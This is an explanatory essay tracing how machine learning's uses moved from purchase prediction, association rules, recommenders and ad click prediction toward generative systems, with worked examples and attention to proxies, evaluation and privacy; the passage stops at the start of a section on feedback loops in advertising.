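# From predicting purchases to conversing, creating and playing: how the uses of machine learning changed, and what that means for safety

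## What a learning system is trained to do, and what came before 1990

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure for fitting a program to data, instead of writing out the program's behaviour step by step. From the 1990s to the early 2010s, companies used it mostly to find statistical associations: which goods people buy together, which film a customer will rate highly, and which advertisement someone will click. Related methods now produce systems that play strategy games, make pictures and video, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer.

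Researchers were working on games and conversation decades before the commercial period, and the commercial uses never stopped, since recommendation and advertising systems still run almost everywhere online. The kind of output people rely on has changed, and with it who can judge whether that output is good. Much of the safety question depends on who can judge the output, because people can correct only the errors they can notice.

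### A model with three parameters

Suppose a shop wants to know which customers will buy something this week. It has two facts about each of them: how many times they visited last month, and whether they opened the last email offer (1 for yes, 0 for no). A simple model combines the facts into a score,

score = w₁ × visits + w₂ × opened + b,

and then squeezes the score into a chance between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The model is this whole function from facts to chance, and w₁, w₂ and b are its parameters. Set them to 0.5, 1.2 and −3, and a customer who came four times and opened the email has a score of 0.2 and a 55% chance of buying. Someone who came once and ignored the email has a score of −2.5 and a chance of about 8%.

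The parameters come from old records, each with a label, the known answer, which here is "bought" or "did not buy". Training searches for parameters whose predictions fit the labels well, and the objective is the number that measures the fit. A common choice is the penalty −ln(p), where p is the chance the model gave to what happened. If the 55% customer buys, the penalty is 0.60; if the 8% customer buys, it is 2.58. After each example, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. When the 8% customer buys, a step size of 0.1 moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.59 and b from −3 to −2.91, while w₂ does not change because the customer had not opened the email. The predicted chance for the same customer rises from 7.6% to 9.0%. The shop repeats this over thousands of records, then tries the model on records it kept out of training, called test data.

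Modern models differ in form and enormously in size. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a copyright article that also explains the technology, gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters.

Even the small model has two weaknesses that matter later. First, a classifier can answer only from the list of answers its makers gave it. Lee and colleagues point out that one built to separate cats from dogs will return "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane. Second, the objective contains only what somebody recorded. The shop's label shows whether a customer bought something, not whether they were glad of it a week later. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy.

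### Prediction, generation and action

A prediction estimates one specified unknown, such as whether a customer will buy something this week. When the week is over, the shop can easily check the prediction against its sales records.

There is no record, like a till receipt, against which to check a generated paragraph, picture or tune. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) write in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* that generation "lacks a clear notion of correctness". This makes an objective hard to define. The user who asked for the work, a paid rater, or a second program that stands in for a rater has to judge it. They judge it by their own taste, by its resemblance to human work or, if it makes factual claims, against facts they may not know.

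A system that chooses actions is judged by what happens next. The rule that picks the next action from the current situation, whether learned or written by hand, is called a policy. In a game, the rules determine what counts as a good result. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that automatic scores made games well suited to learning without people labelling thousands of examples. However, the result may come only after many moves, and it does not show which move lost the game. Outside games, someone must also decide what a good result is, and some actions cannot be undone.

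In practice, these kinds of output overlap. If the shop sends a voucher to every customer above 50%, its prediction becomes part of a policy, and the vouchers change the purchases on which the next model will train. Text generators get most of their training from predicting the next word of an existing text, with the actual next word as the label. What the training objective measured and what people do with the output are therefore separate questions.

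The same shop illustrates the mathematical difference between predicting and generating. Its model gives P(y|x), the probability of the label y once the facts x are known. A generative model represents a distribution from which one can draw new examples. Suppose that 20 customers in 100 visit often and opened the email, and that 11 of those 20 bought something. Then P(y|x) for such a customer is 11/20, or 55%, while the joint probability of being that sort of customer and also buying is 11/100. With a full table of joint probabilities, one can invent a plausible new customer by picking a row at random according to those probabilities. The 55% alone is not enough to do this, because it does not show how common such customers are. The 55% can, however, be calculated from the joint table by dividing 0.11 by 0.20.

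Nobody can write out such a table for sentences, so language models build the distribution up from conditional pieces:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂|w₁) × … × P(wₙ|w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The program draws a word, adds it to the text and draws the next. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a sentence about where one likes to go in the summer is more likely to end in "beach" than in "slopes", but "beach" and "pool" may be about equally likely. Chance determines which word the program draws, so the same request can produce different outputs.

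Li and colleagues show that generating can be either harder or easier than predicting, even though the joint distribution contains more information. In their setting, an opponent picks a hidden set of valid items and reveals members one at a time. The generator must keep naming new members without being told whether it succeeded. They prove that for some families of sets this is possible even though no method can learn to predict whether an arbitrary item belongs, and that for other families the reverse holds. For example, someone who has seen 4, 8 and 12, and knows that the hidden rule is either "even numbers" or "multiples of four", can safely keep naming multiples of four without knowing whether 6 belongs. The proofs set no limit on computation and count any valid item as a success, however dull, so they do not measure the quality of any real system. But they suggest how a program could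 produce acceptable text and still be a poor judge of text.

Any of these systems may be narrow or general-purpose. The shop's model is narrow because people can use it only for the one task its makers trained it to do. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks, including tasks its makers never specified. Testing it is a different problem because testers cannot list its uses in advance.

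### Games and conversation, 1950–1966

In 1950, before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed, Alan Turing proposed to test machines by conversation. In his imitation game, as Haigh describes it, a judge converses over separate teleprinter links with a person and a machine. The machine passes if judges mistake it for a human at least as often as they mistake a man pretending to be a woman for an actual woman. The result rests on the judges' impressions, and the threshold for passing depends on how easily people fool each other. Textbooks later dropped the test, after early forecasts of human-like machines had failed.

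Arthur Samuel chose checkers for *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) because it has definite rules and a definite goal, and because enough people know the game to follow what the program is doing. His program looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine.

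The simplest of its learning methods was rote. The program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. When a later three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already included three further moves of analysis, so the search in effect reached six moves deep. Samuel also let the program play both sides of the board, which he found especially useful early in learning. He reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote the program. But eight years later, he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not beat checkers masters.

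Samuel's remarks on the objective have held up better than his program's playing strength. He set the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, and observed that with the sign reversed the program would play "give-away" checkers and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. The learning procedure had no way to detect this mistake. He also found a subtler fault. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually wins, so nothing makes a program that compares only winning scores choose the shorter route. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it lay in the future, and he blamed the failure of several early learning attempts on the lack of such a "direction sense".

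He also knew that his method was narrow. It worked on the computers of 1959, but it had to be reprogrammed for each new application. He thought that training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

The most famous early conversation program did not learn. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at MIT that scanned a typed sentence from left to right for keywords in a dictionary. Keywords could have ranks, and the highest-ranking one determined which rules to try. For example, the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then put the third part into a stock phrase and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum compared the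 program to a foreigner who catches only a few words but wants to appear interested.

If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reused something it had stored earlier. In the published sample, a woman types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The program had stored her earlier sentence, which contained "my", and used it because it found no keyword in "Bullies", though the reply looks like insight.

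Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users supplied the understanding themselves, and some were hard to convince that no human was typing. Users wanted privacy to confide in the program (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). Weizenbaum saw a danger in this, since people were already basing important decisions on computer output and had to judge how far to believe it. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in conversation and had never meant to invent a chatbot, but ELIZA's fame obscured that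 purpose.

### Expert systems and the loss of a name

Like ELIZA, the expert systems behind the first big commercial boom in artificial intelligence applied rules written by people. An expert system combines a store of if-then rules with a program that chains them together. Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each error to the rule that caused it. Haigh recounts the boom in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' requirements for computers from the manufacturer DEC into factory configurations. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

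The problem with expert systems was maintaining them. Companies bought the software to replace scarce experts, then found they needed to hire new experts to look after it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few firms could afford that, particularly as a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as ambitious prototypes in research laboratories but became standard business tools. A shop's purchase model also becomes outdated, but the shop can retrain it on new receipts, whereas someone had to find and rewrite the outdated rules in an expert system.

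The name "artificial intelligence" fell out of favour when the market collapsed. At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which funding collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects, and by the end of the decade much of this was happening. Calling a project AI no longer helped it get resources inside a company, and in the 1990s vendors sold rule-based automation as "business logic". Neural-network researchers also avoided the name because the AI societies favoured hand-coded symbols and had long excluded their work. They called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, and "artificial intelligence" became popular again only after neural networks later succeeded.

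### IBM's word counts

Today's artificial intelligence systems are statistical, but Haigh argues in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been the right name for the field from the 1950s on, but Haigh calls the implication that it was always statistical "quite wrong". He is persuasive about the dominant work, since neither ELIZA nor XCON drew its rules from data. Some less prominent work did use adjustable numerical weights, including Samuel's program, which adjusted them through play, and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a late-1950s image recogniser that Haigh describes as having 512 of them.

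Statistical methods broke through in language, in work by a group that did not regard it as artificial intelligence. During the 1970s IBM, which hoped that speech recognition would sell mainframes, let Fred Jelinek's group try to build a recogniser without giving it knowledge about the world. Linguists had good reasons to think that a machine needed such knowledge to parse a sentence. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike, and only someone who knows that fruit flies exist will see that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. In outline, a statistical recogniser looks for the word sequence W that makes P(sounds|W) × P(W) as large as possible. It estimates P(W) by counting how often words appear together in text. "There" and "their" sound the same, but "there" is far more common after "over" in English text, so the program can favour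 it without any rule about adverbs.

Counting needs a great deal of text, and in the 1970s little of it was in machine-readable form. IBM's largest supply was 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM's group used the probabilities for the next word to recover what a person had already said, so it could check every transcript against the speaker's words. The language model behind ChatGPT also uses next-word probabilities, but to write something new. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, and as processors and storage became cheap the work no longer needed a mainframe.

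## Shopping baskets and film ratings: finding associations in purchase data, 1990–2009

Jelinek's group at IBM counted which words occur together. In the early 1990s, researchers at another IBM laboratory, in San Jose, similarly counted which products people bought together. Until then, most shops' computers held only totals, such as a week's beer sales. Bar codes let shops store each basket separately, and retailers collected records that they had few ways to search. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) defined the kind of search that became standard.

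An association rule is a statement of the form "baskets that contain X tend to contain Y as well". Agrawal and colleagues judged a rule by its support and its confidence. Support is the share of all baskets that contain both X and Y, and confidence is the share of baskets with X that also contain Y. Suppose that, of 1,000 baskets, 100 hold nappies, 200 hold beer and 40 hold both. The rule from nappies to beer then has a support of 4% (40/1,000) and a confidence of 40% (40/100).

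Whether 40% is a lot depends on how popular beer is. If half of all baskets held beer, it would mean that people with nappies bought beer less often than other customers. Analysts therefore also use lift, which compares the joint purchases with what chance alone would produce:

lift = P(X and Y) / (P(X) × P(Y)) = 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 2.

If the two purchases had nothing to do with each other, the shop would expect 20 baskets with both. It has 40.

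Agrawal and colleagues tried their method on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, recorded by department. They searched for every rule with at least 1% support and 50% confidence. The strongest rule was that 98.8% of transactions with tyres also included automotive services, with a support of 5.79%, or about 2,700 transactions. Their figures imply that about 16.5% of all transactions included automotive services, so the lift is about 6. The association is real and strong, but managers would already have known that people who buy tyres have them fitted.

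### Why a rare pair rules out every larger set

The counting is manageable with 63 departments. A supermarket with 1,000 products has 499,500 possible pairs, about 166 million triples and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets in all, so a program cannot count every set.

The program does not have to count every combination of items. Every basket that contains bread, milk and beer also contains bread and beer, so the triple can never be more common than the pair. If bread and beer together fall below the support threshold, so does every larger set that includes them, and the program can discard those sets without counting them. The 1993 method already used this fact, but it built its list of sets to count while reading the baskets, and many of those sets turned out to be rare. In *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, Agrawal and Srikant (1994) introduced Apriori, an algorithm that built the list before each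 reading, using only the sets that had met the threshold in the previous round.

Their example has four baskets, shown here with goods replacing the original item numbers: (1) bread, milk and eggs; (2) nappies, milk and beer; (3) bread, nappies, milk and beer; and (4) nappies and beer. The threshold is two baskets.

1. The program counts single goods. Eggs appear once, so it drops them. The other four goods pass.
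2. It forms the six pairs of those four goods and counts them. Bread with nappies and bread with beer appear only once each. The pairs that pass are bread and milk, nappies and milk, nappies and beer, and milk and beer.
3. It looks for triples whose pairs have all passed. Only nappies, milk and beer qualifies. The program counts it, finds it in two baskets and keeps it.
4. No set of four is possible, so the counting stops.

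Dividing these counts gives each rule's confidence. Two baskets contain milk and beer, and both also contain nappies, so the rule from milk and beer to nappies has a confidence of 2/2, or 100%. Three baskets contain nappies and beer, and two of them also contain milk, so the rule from nappies and beer to milk has a confidence of 2/3.

For larger sets, the program keeps the items in a fixed order and joins two sets that differ only in their last item. It then deletes any result that has a rare subset. Suppose the triples that passed are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}. Joining gives {1,2,3,4} and {1,3,4,5}, but {1,4,5} is not on the list, so the program deletes {1,3,4,5}. That leaves one set to count, whereas the older method would have started counting five sets when it reached a basket with all five items.

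Apriori was much faster than SETM, a competing algorithm built around standard database operations. On one artificial set of 100,000 transactions, with a support threshold of 0.5%, Apriori took 15.3 seconds and SETM took 1,878. Agrawal and Srikant generated these data with a program that simulated shoppers buying goods in sets, so the timings show how well the algorithm handles large datasets but not whether the rules it finds are useful.

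Apriori is machine learning only in a loose sense, since it has no parameters to adjust and no prediction error to reduce. People choose the thresholds and read the list of rules it produces. The list can be long, and some of the associations can be due to chance. If 1,000 products were all unrelated, a statistical test with the usual 5% error rate would still flag about 25,000 pairs. Agrawal and Srikant did not try to automate the choice of useful rules, and wrote that a working system would need human guidance.

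### Beer and nappies

The shop with 1,000 baskets cannot decide from a lift of 2 whether to move the beer next to the nappies. Suppose 200 of the baskets come from the early evening, and that 60 of them hold nappies, 120 hold beer and 36 hold both. The other 800 come from the rest of the day, and 40 of them hold nappies, 80 hold beer and 4 hold both. The totals are the same as in the original example, but 60% of the evening baskets and 10% of the others hold beer, whether or not they hold nappies, so the lift is 1 in each period. People who shop after work buy more of both products, and once the shop knows the hour, knowing that a basket holds nappies does not help it predict whether the basket also holds beer.

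Even an association that survived every such split would describe only purchases made with the shelves as they stood. Parents might forget the beer because it is at the far end of the shop, in which case moving it would increase sales, or they might buy it wherever it is, in which case moving it would make no difference. The same 40 baskets fit both explanations. To find out which is right, the shop would have to move the beer in some randomly chosen branches and compare their sales with those of the others.

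The example comes from the best-known story in data mining, as the search for patterns in large databases came to be called in the 1990s. The Register's *The parable of the beer and diapers* (2006) retells a version in which Wal-Mart discovered that young men who buy nappies on Friday afternoons also tend to buy beer, so it put the two side by side and sold more beer. Other versions credit the Thrifty PayLess chain or an unnamed grocer. *Birth of a legend* (Rao, 1998) traced the story to Thomas Blischok, who worked for the computer company NCR and studied the Osco Drug chain in 1992.

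Blischok's team did carry out that study, examining 1.2 million baskets from 25 shops. By his account, customers tended to buy beer and nappies together between 5 and 7 p.m. But Osco never moved the beer, according to *Are beer and diapers on your shopping list this week?*, ITBusiness.ca's report of his tenth-anniversary talk. The chain dropped about 5,000 slow-moving products and rearranged the rest, and Blischok said customers then thought the selection had grown.

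The people close to the work disagree about where the pattern came from. TDWI's *Beer and Diapers* (2016) credits it to Karen Heath, a consultant who was looking for goods that sell alongside baby products, which have high margins. She used ordinary database queries rather than a pattern-finding algorithm. Fawcett (2000), in *Origin of "diapers and beer"*, passed on a different account from Lounette Dyer, who knew some of the team. She wrote that Blischok had "dreamed up" the example when he needed a snappy one for sales material, and that to her knowledge no data the team analysed had ever supported it. Her account reached Fawcett through a third person, and none of these reports gives a support, a confidence or a lift. The study is well attested, and so is the fact that the beer stayed where it was, since the man with most reason to claim otherwise admitted it. The evidence for the association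 is the word of people who were selling the analysis. The young fathers, the Friday and the extra beer sales seem to be embellishments.

According to TDWI, the analyst Mark Madsen looked for a correlation between beer and nappy purchases in several retailers' data during the 1990s. He found it at some drugstore chains, but not at another or at a grocery chain. In 1997 he found a correlation of 0.95 and asked the company about it. The staff had read in a trade magazine that the two products were correlated, and had put them side by side in every shop. This had produced the correlation, much as a shop's vouchers alter its later sales records.

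### From baskets to individual customers

Association rules describe customers in general, but a recommender system has to choose items for each customer. The usual method became collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from other people's behaviour and needs no description of the goods. Early systems searched for customers with similar histories and recommended what those customers had bought.

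Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, explained why this did not suit Amazon, which by then had more than 29 million customers and several million products. Comparing each visitor with everybody else took too long, and shortcuts made the recommendations worse. Amazon compared products instead. For each product, its program went through the customers who had bought it, recorded everything else they had bought, and computed a similarity for each pair of products. A common measure is the cosine, which for simple purchase records is

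similarity(A, B) = n(A and B) / √(n(A) × n(B)),

where n counts customers. If the nappies and beer in the earlier example were the purchases of 1,000 separate customers, their similarity would be 40/√(100 × 200), or 0.28.

The program did this slow work in advance. When a customer visited, it only had to look up products similar to the ones that person had already bought or rated, and rank them. The time this took depended on the length of the customer's history, not on the size of the shop. Linden and colleagues reported that people clicked on these recommendations, and bought from them, far more often than from banner advertisements or bestseller lists. The comparison shows that the recommendations were relevant but, as with moving the beer, it doesn't show how many of those customers would have found the same book anyway.

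### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, asked its customers to rate films from one to five stars. In October 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It published about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films, and kept back others on which to score the entries. The measure was the root mean squared error:

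RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ).

Because RMSE squares each error before averaging, large errors raise it disproportionately. Two predictions that are each half a star off have an RMSE of 0.5, but if one is exact and the other is a full star off, the RMSE is 0.71, even though the average error is the same. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the hidden test ratings, so the target was 0.8572.

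A table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells, and the published ratings fill little more than 1% of them. The most influential way of predicting the rest was matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky, members of the team that eventually won, explained in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). The model gives every user u a short list of numbers, pᵤ, and every film i a list of the same length, qᵢ. Its prediction is

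r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + qᵢ · pᵤ.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how far above or below that average the user tends to rate, bᵢ is the same for the film's ratings, and qᵢ · pᵤ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the average is 3.6, the user rates 0.3 below it, the film scores 0.4 above it, and the lists are (0.6, 0.2) for the user and (1.0, −0.5) for the film. The last term is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the prediction is 3.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.2 stars.

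Training looks for the numbers that minimise

Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²),

with the sum running over the known ratings. The part multiplied by λ penalises large values, which keeps the model from memorising the few ratings it has for each person. If the user in the example gave the film five stars, the error is 0.8. Leaving the penalty aside, a step size of 0.1 moves the user's list by 0.1 × 0.8 times the film's list, to (0.68, 0.16), and adjusts the film's list in the same way.

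Nobody chooses what the entries mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by their first two entries, one axis ran roughly from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. This pattern came from the ratings alone, since the program had no information about genre or plot.

Matrix factorisation alone did not reach a 10% improvement. The leading teams blended the predictions of hundreds of models, then merged with one another to blend more. In 2009 a combined team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached a score of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival coalition matched that score to four decimal places but lost because it submitted about twenty minutes later.

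Netflix deployed matrix factorisation and one other method from an early stage of the contest, but never the winning blend. Two of its engineers, Amatriain and Basilico, wrote in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* (2012) that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. The company had also moved into streaming, where it could see what people watched and when they stopped. Predicted ratings were only a rough proxy for what a customer wanted, since someone may give a solemn documentary five stars and still not want to watch it on a given evening. The test ratings also covered only films that people had chosen to rate, whereas a recommender has to judge films they have not chosen.

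### Prediction without explanation

No one could simply explain why the winning blend predicted four stars for a film and not three. The historian Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, treats it as the most famous case of a longer change, in which practitioners came to judge a model by how well it predicts, even if it does not describe the process that produced the data. He calls this attitude instrumentalism and traces it to laboratories outside university statistics that the American military and intelligence agencies paid to pick out tanks and aeroplanes in reconnaissance photographs. By the late 1960s most of these researchers cared little whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified correctly. Soviet researchers came to a similar view of prediction. In the 1990s companies had large databases and little idea what to do with them (one data-mining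 researcher called the typical one a "write-only, data tomb"), so they adopted the tools.

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had consulted on problems such as predicting pollution in Los Angeles, argued for this change in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He placed 98% of statisticians in the first culture, which assumes a formula for how nature turns causes x into outcomes y, fits its parameters, and draws conclusions from them. The second treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts y from x on new data. Breiman argued that the first culture's conclusions often described its formula rather than nature, because the usual checks seldom reject a wrong formula and several formulas with quite different implications may fit the same data equally well. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard statistical model mispredicted who would survive 17.4%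 of the time. The error rate was 12.3% for his random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of branching questions.

The journal printed replies from other statisticians, and the sharpest came from David Cox and Bradley Efron. Efron had urged colleagues since 1979 to rebuild their theory around computing, but he thought the essay read like a case for black boxes with many knobs, and held that the point of science is to open such boxes. He also warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones, partly because complicated methods are harder to criticise. Cox objected that people often need predictions about conditions unlike those in the data, such as how a cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect the number of cancers. He thought such predictions become steadily less reliable without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman answered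 that the aim was accurate information, and that a simple model provides little of it if it predicts badly.

Breiman's argument fits the Netflix Prize well, because the test ratings came from the same process as the training ratings, so the scores showed whose predictions were more accurate. Cox's argument fits the beer example, because a shop that moves its shelves needs to predict purchases under conditions its receipts do not cover, and accuracy on held-out receipts would not help much with that. Judea Pearl later made a related complaint, dismissing such learning as "curve fitting".

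The predictive culture prevailed in most commercial work, where companies could check a forecast of a purchase, or soon of a click, within days. Jones goes further and argues that the revival of neural networks from about 2012 "rests squarely" on the earlier acceptance of inscrutable blends. He cannot prove this in a short essay, since faster processors and larger data sets arrived in the same years. But that acceptance would help explain why opacity was by then a much smaller obstacle to neural networks than it had been a generation earlier.

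### Finding a person in the ratings

A poor film recommendation does little harm, and the main safety worry about these systems was privacy. Purchase records were commercially valuable because they could be connected to people. McCarthy (2000), a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed that programs should infer facts about shoppers from their receipts, and suggested that they might work out which anonymous cash baskets came from the same customer. He offered this as a research goal, but the same method could also be used to attack shoppers' privacy.

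Netflix replaced its subscribers' names with numbers before publishing their ratings, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) that this gave little protection. Their attacker knows a few films that a person has rated, with approximate scores and dates, perhaps from a conversation at work. The attacker's program compares this information with every record in the data and gives a record points when it has a similar rating for the same film at about the same time. Films with fewer ratings earn more points. The weight is 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program names a match only if the best record's score exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it reports no match, which guards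 against picking a stranger when the person is not in the data.

Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in the data. Two ratings and dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Blurring the details a little would not have helped much, because the variety of taste that made collaborative filtering useful also meant that hardly any two people had seen the same set of films.

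Narayanan and Shmatikov then looked for matches between the Netflix data and public ratings from about 50 users of the Internet Movie Database, where many people post under their own names. They found two apparent matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidates. Gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance, but the researchers had no independent way to confirm either identity, and the sample was too small to estimate how many subscribers were exposed in this way. A match links a named person to every rating in the Netflix record, including ratings of films that might lead others to guess that person's politics, religion or sexuality.

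In December 2009 a group of subscribers sued Netflix over the release. One, a mother who had not told those around her that she was a lesbian, feared her rental history would reveal it. Netflix had already announced a second contest, with data that would include customers' ages, genders and postcodes. It cancelled the contest in March 2010, after the lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator.

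## Advertising and social media feeds, and the research they paid for, 2000–2016

Netflix could check a predicted rating only once the customer had rated the film, but a search engine that predicts whether someone will click an advertisement can check its prediction almost at once. Every prediction also affects the search engine's income, because search advertisers usually pay by the click. In *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing*, Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010) put search advertising revenue at $25 billion a year or more, and wrote that it made up the overwhelming majority of what Google, Yahoo and Bing earned.

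Social media companies used the same kind of prediction to decide what people saw in their feeds. Advertising profits also paid for laboratories that worked on pictures, speech and games, so this period influenced later systems that have little to do with selling.

### How an auction picks an advertisement

An advertiser gives the search engine keywords and a bid, the most it will pay for a click. When someone types a matching query, the engine holds an auction among the eligible ads before the page appears. The engine earns money only when someone clicks, so it ranks each ad by its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, which is the income it can expect from showing the ad once.

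Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 per click for an ad with a predicted click rate of 1%, and advertiser B bids $0.50 per click for an ad with a predicted rate of 5%. A thousand views should bring A's ad 10 clicks, worth $20 at A's bid, and B's ad 50 clicks, worth $25 at B's bid. B's ad therefore gets the top position, even though B bid a quarter as much as A.

B pays less than its full bid. Under the usual rule, the generalised second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. A's score is $0.02 per view, so B pays the bid that matches it, $0.02/0.05 = $0.40 per click. This rule spares advertisers from repeatedly adjusting their bids to find the lowest one that still wins.

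If B's true click rate is 3%, a thousand views of B are worth only $15 at its bid, and the search engine should have shown A. Instead, it shows B and collects $0.40 for each of 30 clicks, or $12. Had it predicted 3% for B, A would have won and paid $0.015/0.01, or $1.50 per click, and its 10 clicks would have brought in $15. The wrong prediction costs the search engine $3 for every thousand views, and A's advertiser loses a position it should have won.

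Google's engineers described their version of this system in *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013). In the accompanying talk, McMahan and colleagues argued that charging by the click aligns the incentives of those involved, since the search engine earns nothing from ads that users ignore. This is a fair reason to charge for clicks rather than views, but people click before they have seen what is behind the ad. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of Bing's ad system, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) pointed out that dishonest advertisers can write ads that attract many clicks and lead to spam sites. Too many irrelevant ads also teach users to ignore all ads. Search engines responded by adding terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the score, and they estimated those terms with further statistical models.

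### Why the prediction has to be right as a number

Google's click model was a very large version of the shop's model from the first section. It used logistic regression, a method named after the logistic curve, which turns a score into a probability. Its inputs included words from the query and the ad, and it had billions of parameters but used only a few hundred for any one ad. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct inputs occurred only once in billions of training examples. The training method therefore set many parameters to exactly zero to reduce the memory the finished model needed.

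The objective was the log loss,

loss = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance and y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. For a single view this is the same penalty as in the shop's model. Over many views, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true rate. If ad B gets 30 clicks in 1,000 views, a constant prediction of 5% has an average loss of 0.140, and a prediction of 1% has a loss of 0.148. At 3% the loss is 0.135, and no other constant prediction does better.

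Predictions that match observed frequencies in this way are calibrated. Microsoft (2016) put the requirement this way in slides about Bing's predictor: "2% prediction means 2% clicks". *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2021) explains that a company needs calibration to calculate expected clicks, but not to sort ads by their chance of a click. Errors that differ between ads do the most damage to an auction. Suppose the model predicts 2% for A, whose true rate is 1%, and correctly predicts 5% for B. It still ranks B as more likely to get a click, but A's score in the auction doubles to $40 per thousand views, against B's $25, so the wrong ad wins. If the model had predicted double the true rate for both ads, the winner and the price would have been right, and only the revenue forecast would have been wrong.

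Google corrected such errors with a second, simpler function that maps predicted click rates to observed ones. If people click only 3% of the ads with a predicted rate of 5%, the function turns 5% into 3%. The engineers also had to correct for a bias they had introduced by sampling. Clicks are rare and therefore informative, so they kept every search that led to a click and only a fraction of the others. Suppose 1,000 searches, each showing one ad, lead to 30 clicks and 970 misses. Keeping a tenth of the misses would leave 30 clicks among 127 examples, an apparent click rate of 24%. Counting each remaining miss ten times restores the 3%.

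Other companies used somewhat different models. Microsoft chose Bing's predictor through an internal competition and had switched to it by summer 2009. The predictor used a curve from the normal distribution in place of the similar logistic curve, and stored a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a combination of decision trees and logistic regression that outperformed either method alone by more than 3%. The trees help because logistic regression only adds up separate effects. If an ad for skis does well only when the user lives near mountains and it is winter, an engineer has to give logistic regression that combination as an input, but a tree can find it by branching on location and then on season.

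### A system that chooses its own training data

The voucher example in the first section showed how a prediction can change the data for the next model. This happens constantly in advertising, because the model learns only about the ads it helped select.

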